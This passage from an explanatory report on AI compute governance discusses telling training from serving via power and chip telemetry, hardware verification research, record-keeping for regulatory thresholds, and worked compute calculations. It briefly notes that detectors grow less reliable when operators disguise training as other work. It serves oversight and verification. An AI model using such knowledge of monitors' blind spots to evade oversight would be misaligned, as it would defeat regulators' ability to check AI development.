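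Congressional leaders agreed in early December to put related measures into the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Neither is law yet. A tracker could show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is computing.

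### How training and serving look from outside

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step. Each processes its share of the text, then they exchange results so they can all apply the same change to the weights. The whole run waits for the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange data, about once a second. This pattern continues day and night for weeks. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, which is larger than the finished weights because it usually includes the numbers needed to continue training. For Tarn's model, each checkpoint would put several terabytes into storage at once.

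Serving needs much less coordination than training. Tarn's terabyte of weights fits into 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a serving cluster of 10,000 chips could consist of 625 groups that hardly communicate. Each group adds new requests as others finish, so its power use has no fixed rhythm. The load usually rises when customers start work and falls when they go to bed. Questions and answers pass through the data centre's outside connection all day, while the servers write little to storage besides logs.

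A cloud company can observe most of this without reading the customer's data, but it can't rely on any single sign. A service with users in every time zone may have a steady load, and a small fine-tuning job may use eight chips for an afternoon and never look like a large training run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise as training because much of it is generating text. In the earlier example, Tarn's model writes ten attempts at a problem and trains on the best one, and writing the attempts takes 77% of the operations. If Tarn divided 10,000 chips between the two tasks in that proportion, about 7,700 would only generate text. The real number would probably be higher, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train.

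Those 7,700 chips do almost exactly what serving chips do, except that their answers go to a scoring program instead of to customers, and each group regularly receives new weights, a terabyte at a time. An ordinary service would load new weights only when the company updated the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and serving may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, partly because developers are using more computation to produce answers and partly because the two kinds of work may come to look more alike on the chip.

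### Experiments on telling them apart

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for measurements such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to those used in large data centres. They used the readings to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a run was training a model. When it was trained on one type of data-centre chip and tested on another, it was still right more than 90% of the time. When it was trained only on consumer chips, it often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

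If training is rare, most of the program's alarms could be false despite its 98% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At the same error rates, a cloud company with 1,000 jobs, 10 of them training, would get about 30 false alarms and 10 correct ones. The company would have good reason to ask a customer about a flagged job, but little reason to cancel the contract because of the alarm alone.

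These counters pose a further problem for a regulator, because the operator controls the software that reads them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Each language model was either answering requests or undergoing one of three kinds of training. Their program separated training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power caused by the optimiser update, when the software changes the model's weights. This is useful for lawyers because changing the weights is also what distinguishes training from serving.

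Nobody is likely to put such a probe on each of 10,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues considered a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre, with software that tracks the one-second rhythm of training even when that rhythm drifts. The software detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only two readings a second. But they tested it on simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger false alarms.

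These tests mostly classified a chip or a building as either training or serving. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also tested a chip that did both. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200. His program learned only the patterns of the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and standing idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day, the chip alternated between serving and bursts of training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The program detected all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The program needs a complete recording of the declared work to learn from. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the alarm stayed on almost the whole time the chip was idle.

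The result is encouraging for detecting reinforcement learning on chips that switch between writing attempts and updating the weights. It is less informative about chips that only write attempts, because they perform no optimiser update to detect. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, and the kinds of training these studies describe do not include reinforcement learning. The studies also didn't measure traffic between machines, which should show most directly whether thousands of chips are working on the same step. In some of the studies, detection became less reliable when an operator disguised training as other work. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that no training took place.

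Even a perfect detector of weight changes would give the wrong total for the European threshold. The compute Tarn used to generate its private synthetic data counts towards the threshold, although generating the data changed no weights. A purely diagnostic evaluation on the same chips does not count, yet the two workloads can look identical on the chip. Telling them apart requires written records of what Tarn intended to do with the text and what it later did with it.

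### The records to keep

The table lists the records that a company should keep for each model, whether it owns its computers or rents them.

| Record | What it should contain | Legal questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute log | Number and type of chips, hours and utilisation for each job | Has the model passed 10^25 or 10^26 operations? Did a modifier use more than a third of the original compute? |
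| Job description | The purpose, the model and the client, written before the job starts | Was the generated text meant for training? Was an evaluation purely diagnostic? Was the work for a company in a restricted country? |
| Dated checkpoints with fingerprints | Weights saved at regular stages, with the run they came from | Do an internal model and a product share a pre-training run? Which version was on sale, and when? |
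| List of copies of the weights | Version, location, keyholder, and dates of copying and deletion | Did a transfer need a licence? Has anyone stored the model in Germany? |
| Estimation method | The formula, the assumptions, who made the estimate and when | When did the two weeks for the European notice begin? Why do the European and Californian totals differ? |

The list of copies should also cover the training data, because a copyright claim like Getty's can depend on where the copying happened.

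A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. A developer can register the fingerprint with a notary or a timestamping service on the day it saves the checkpoint. The developer can later prove that this exact file existed by that date, without having shown the weights to anyone in the meantime.

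The fingerprint doesn't show how the developer produced the checkpoint. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an earlier proposal for "training transcripts", in which a developer saves snapshots of the weights during training. An auditor with two successive snapshots and the data used between them can repeat that stretch of training and check that the resulting weights nearly match the second snapshot. Repeating one day of an 81-day run would take about 1.2% of the run's computation. The auditor would need access to valuable weights and data, so the developer would probably insist that the check take place on its own premises.

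Job descriptions are the easiest of these records to write and to doubt. A label of "evaluation" proves very little if the company added it after a regulator asked about the job. A description written before the job started is better evidence, especially if it matches the storage logs and the engineers' messages from that week.

A customer's log of its own activity needs outside support, such as the cloud company's invoices. These show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and the cloud company has no obvious reason to understate either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses meters inside the chip that would count clock cycles or other signs of computation. A regulator would have more reason to trust such a count than the customer's spreadsheet. Confidential computing could then let the customer prove particular facts about a job without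 revealing its code or data.

The cloud company needs its own records. Katten recommends that data centres find out who ultimately owns their customers, have customers state what they will use the chips for, including any training, and add up the computing power each corporate group uses across linked sites. The firm also suggests contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and allow the data centre to audit the customer and suspend the service. The data centre can compare the customer's statement, which may be false, with the power and network readings.

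### Ten thousand chips for sixty days

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days. The cloud company doesn't know what the customer did with them, but it can calculate the most they could have done. For this it can use the European Commission's hardware formula. Sixty days are 5.184 million seconds. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of it, the total is:

10,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.1×10^25

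This much computation is enough to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. It exceeds the European threshold for systemic risk, which the customer would have passed on day 29, but is about a fifth of the 10^26-operation threshold in California and New York.

The assumptions matter, above all the peak speed, which depends on the precision the customer used.

| Peak operations per second | Share of peak reached | Total in 60 days | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
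|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 40% | 2.1×10^25 | Yes | No |
| 10^15 | 100% | 5.2×10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2×10^15 | 40% | 4.1×10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2×10^15 | 100% | 1.04×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 5×10^15 | 40% | 1.04×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

No training run reaches 100%, but the cloud company can use that figure to set a limit it can defend without knowing anything about the customer's software. At a peak of 10^15, for instance, an 11-day rental could not have reached 10^25 by itself, however well the customer used the chips.

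The calculation covers only this rental. If the customer is Tarn, it would pass California's threshold on the twelfth day of further training at 40% of 10^15, even without counting its synthetic data. If the hospital group further trained Tarn's model for the whole 60 days, it would stay below the 3.4×10^25 operations at which a modifier normally becomes a provider in Europe. The cloud company's records would look the same in both cases, so the company has to ask which model the customer started from.

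If the customer is Heron and the data centre is in Malaysia, 10,000 H100s are more than 13 times the threshold in the November rule, and showing that Heron only served a model wouldn't remove the need for a licence. WilmerHale notes that an older rule already applies to chips exported for a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power. Heron would exceed that share if the data centre had 16,000 such chips in all.

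Suppose a European customer says it trained nothing and used the whole cluster to serve a model the size of Tarn's. At the same 40%, the chips could process about 350 billion tokens a day. At four bytes per token, roughly 1.4 terabytes of questions and answers should have passed through the data centre's outside connection each day. If the connection carried only a small fraction of that, the chips were either idle much of the time or doing something else. They might have been generating training data, which stays inside the building and could easily look like serving in readings from a probe on the chips.

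If the customer admits to some training, the cloud company can compare its log with the invoice, which covers 14.4 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for 13.9 million of them, the missing half million could have added at most 7.2×10^23 operations at 40% of peak. A customer that declared 5×10^24 operations of training would still be well below the European threshold. A customer that declared 9.8×10^24 would have to account for the missing hours, because they could put its total above the threshold.
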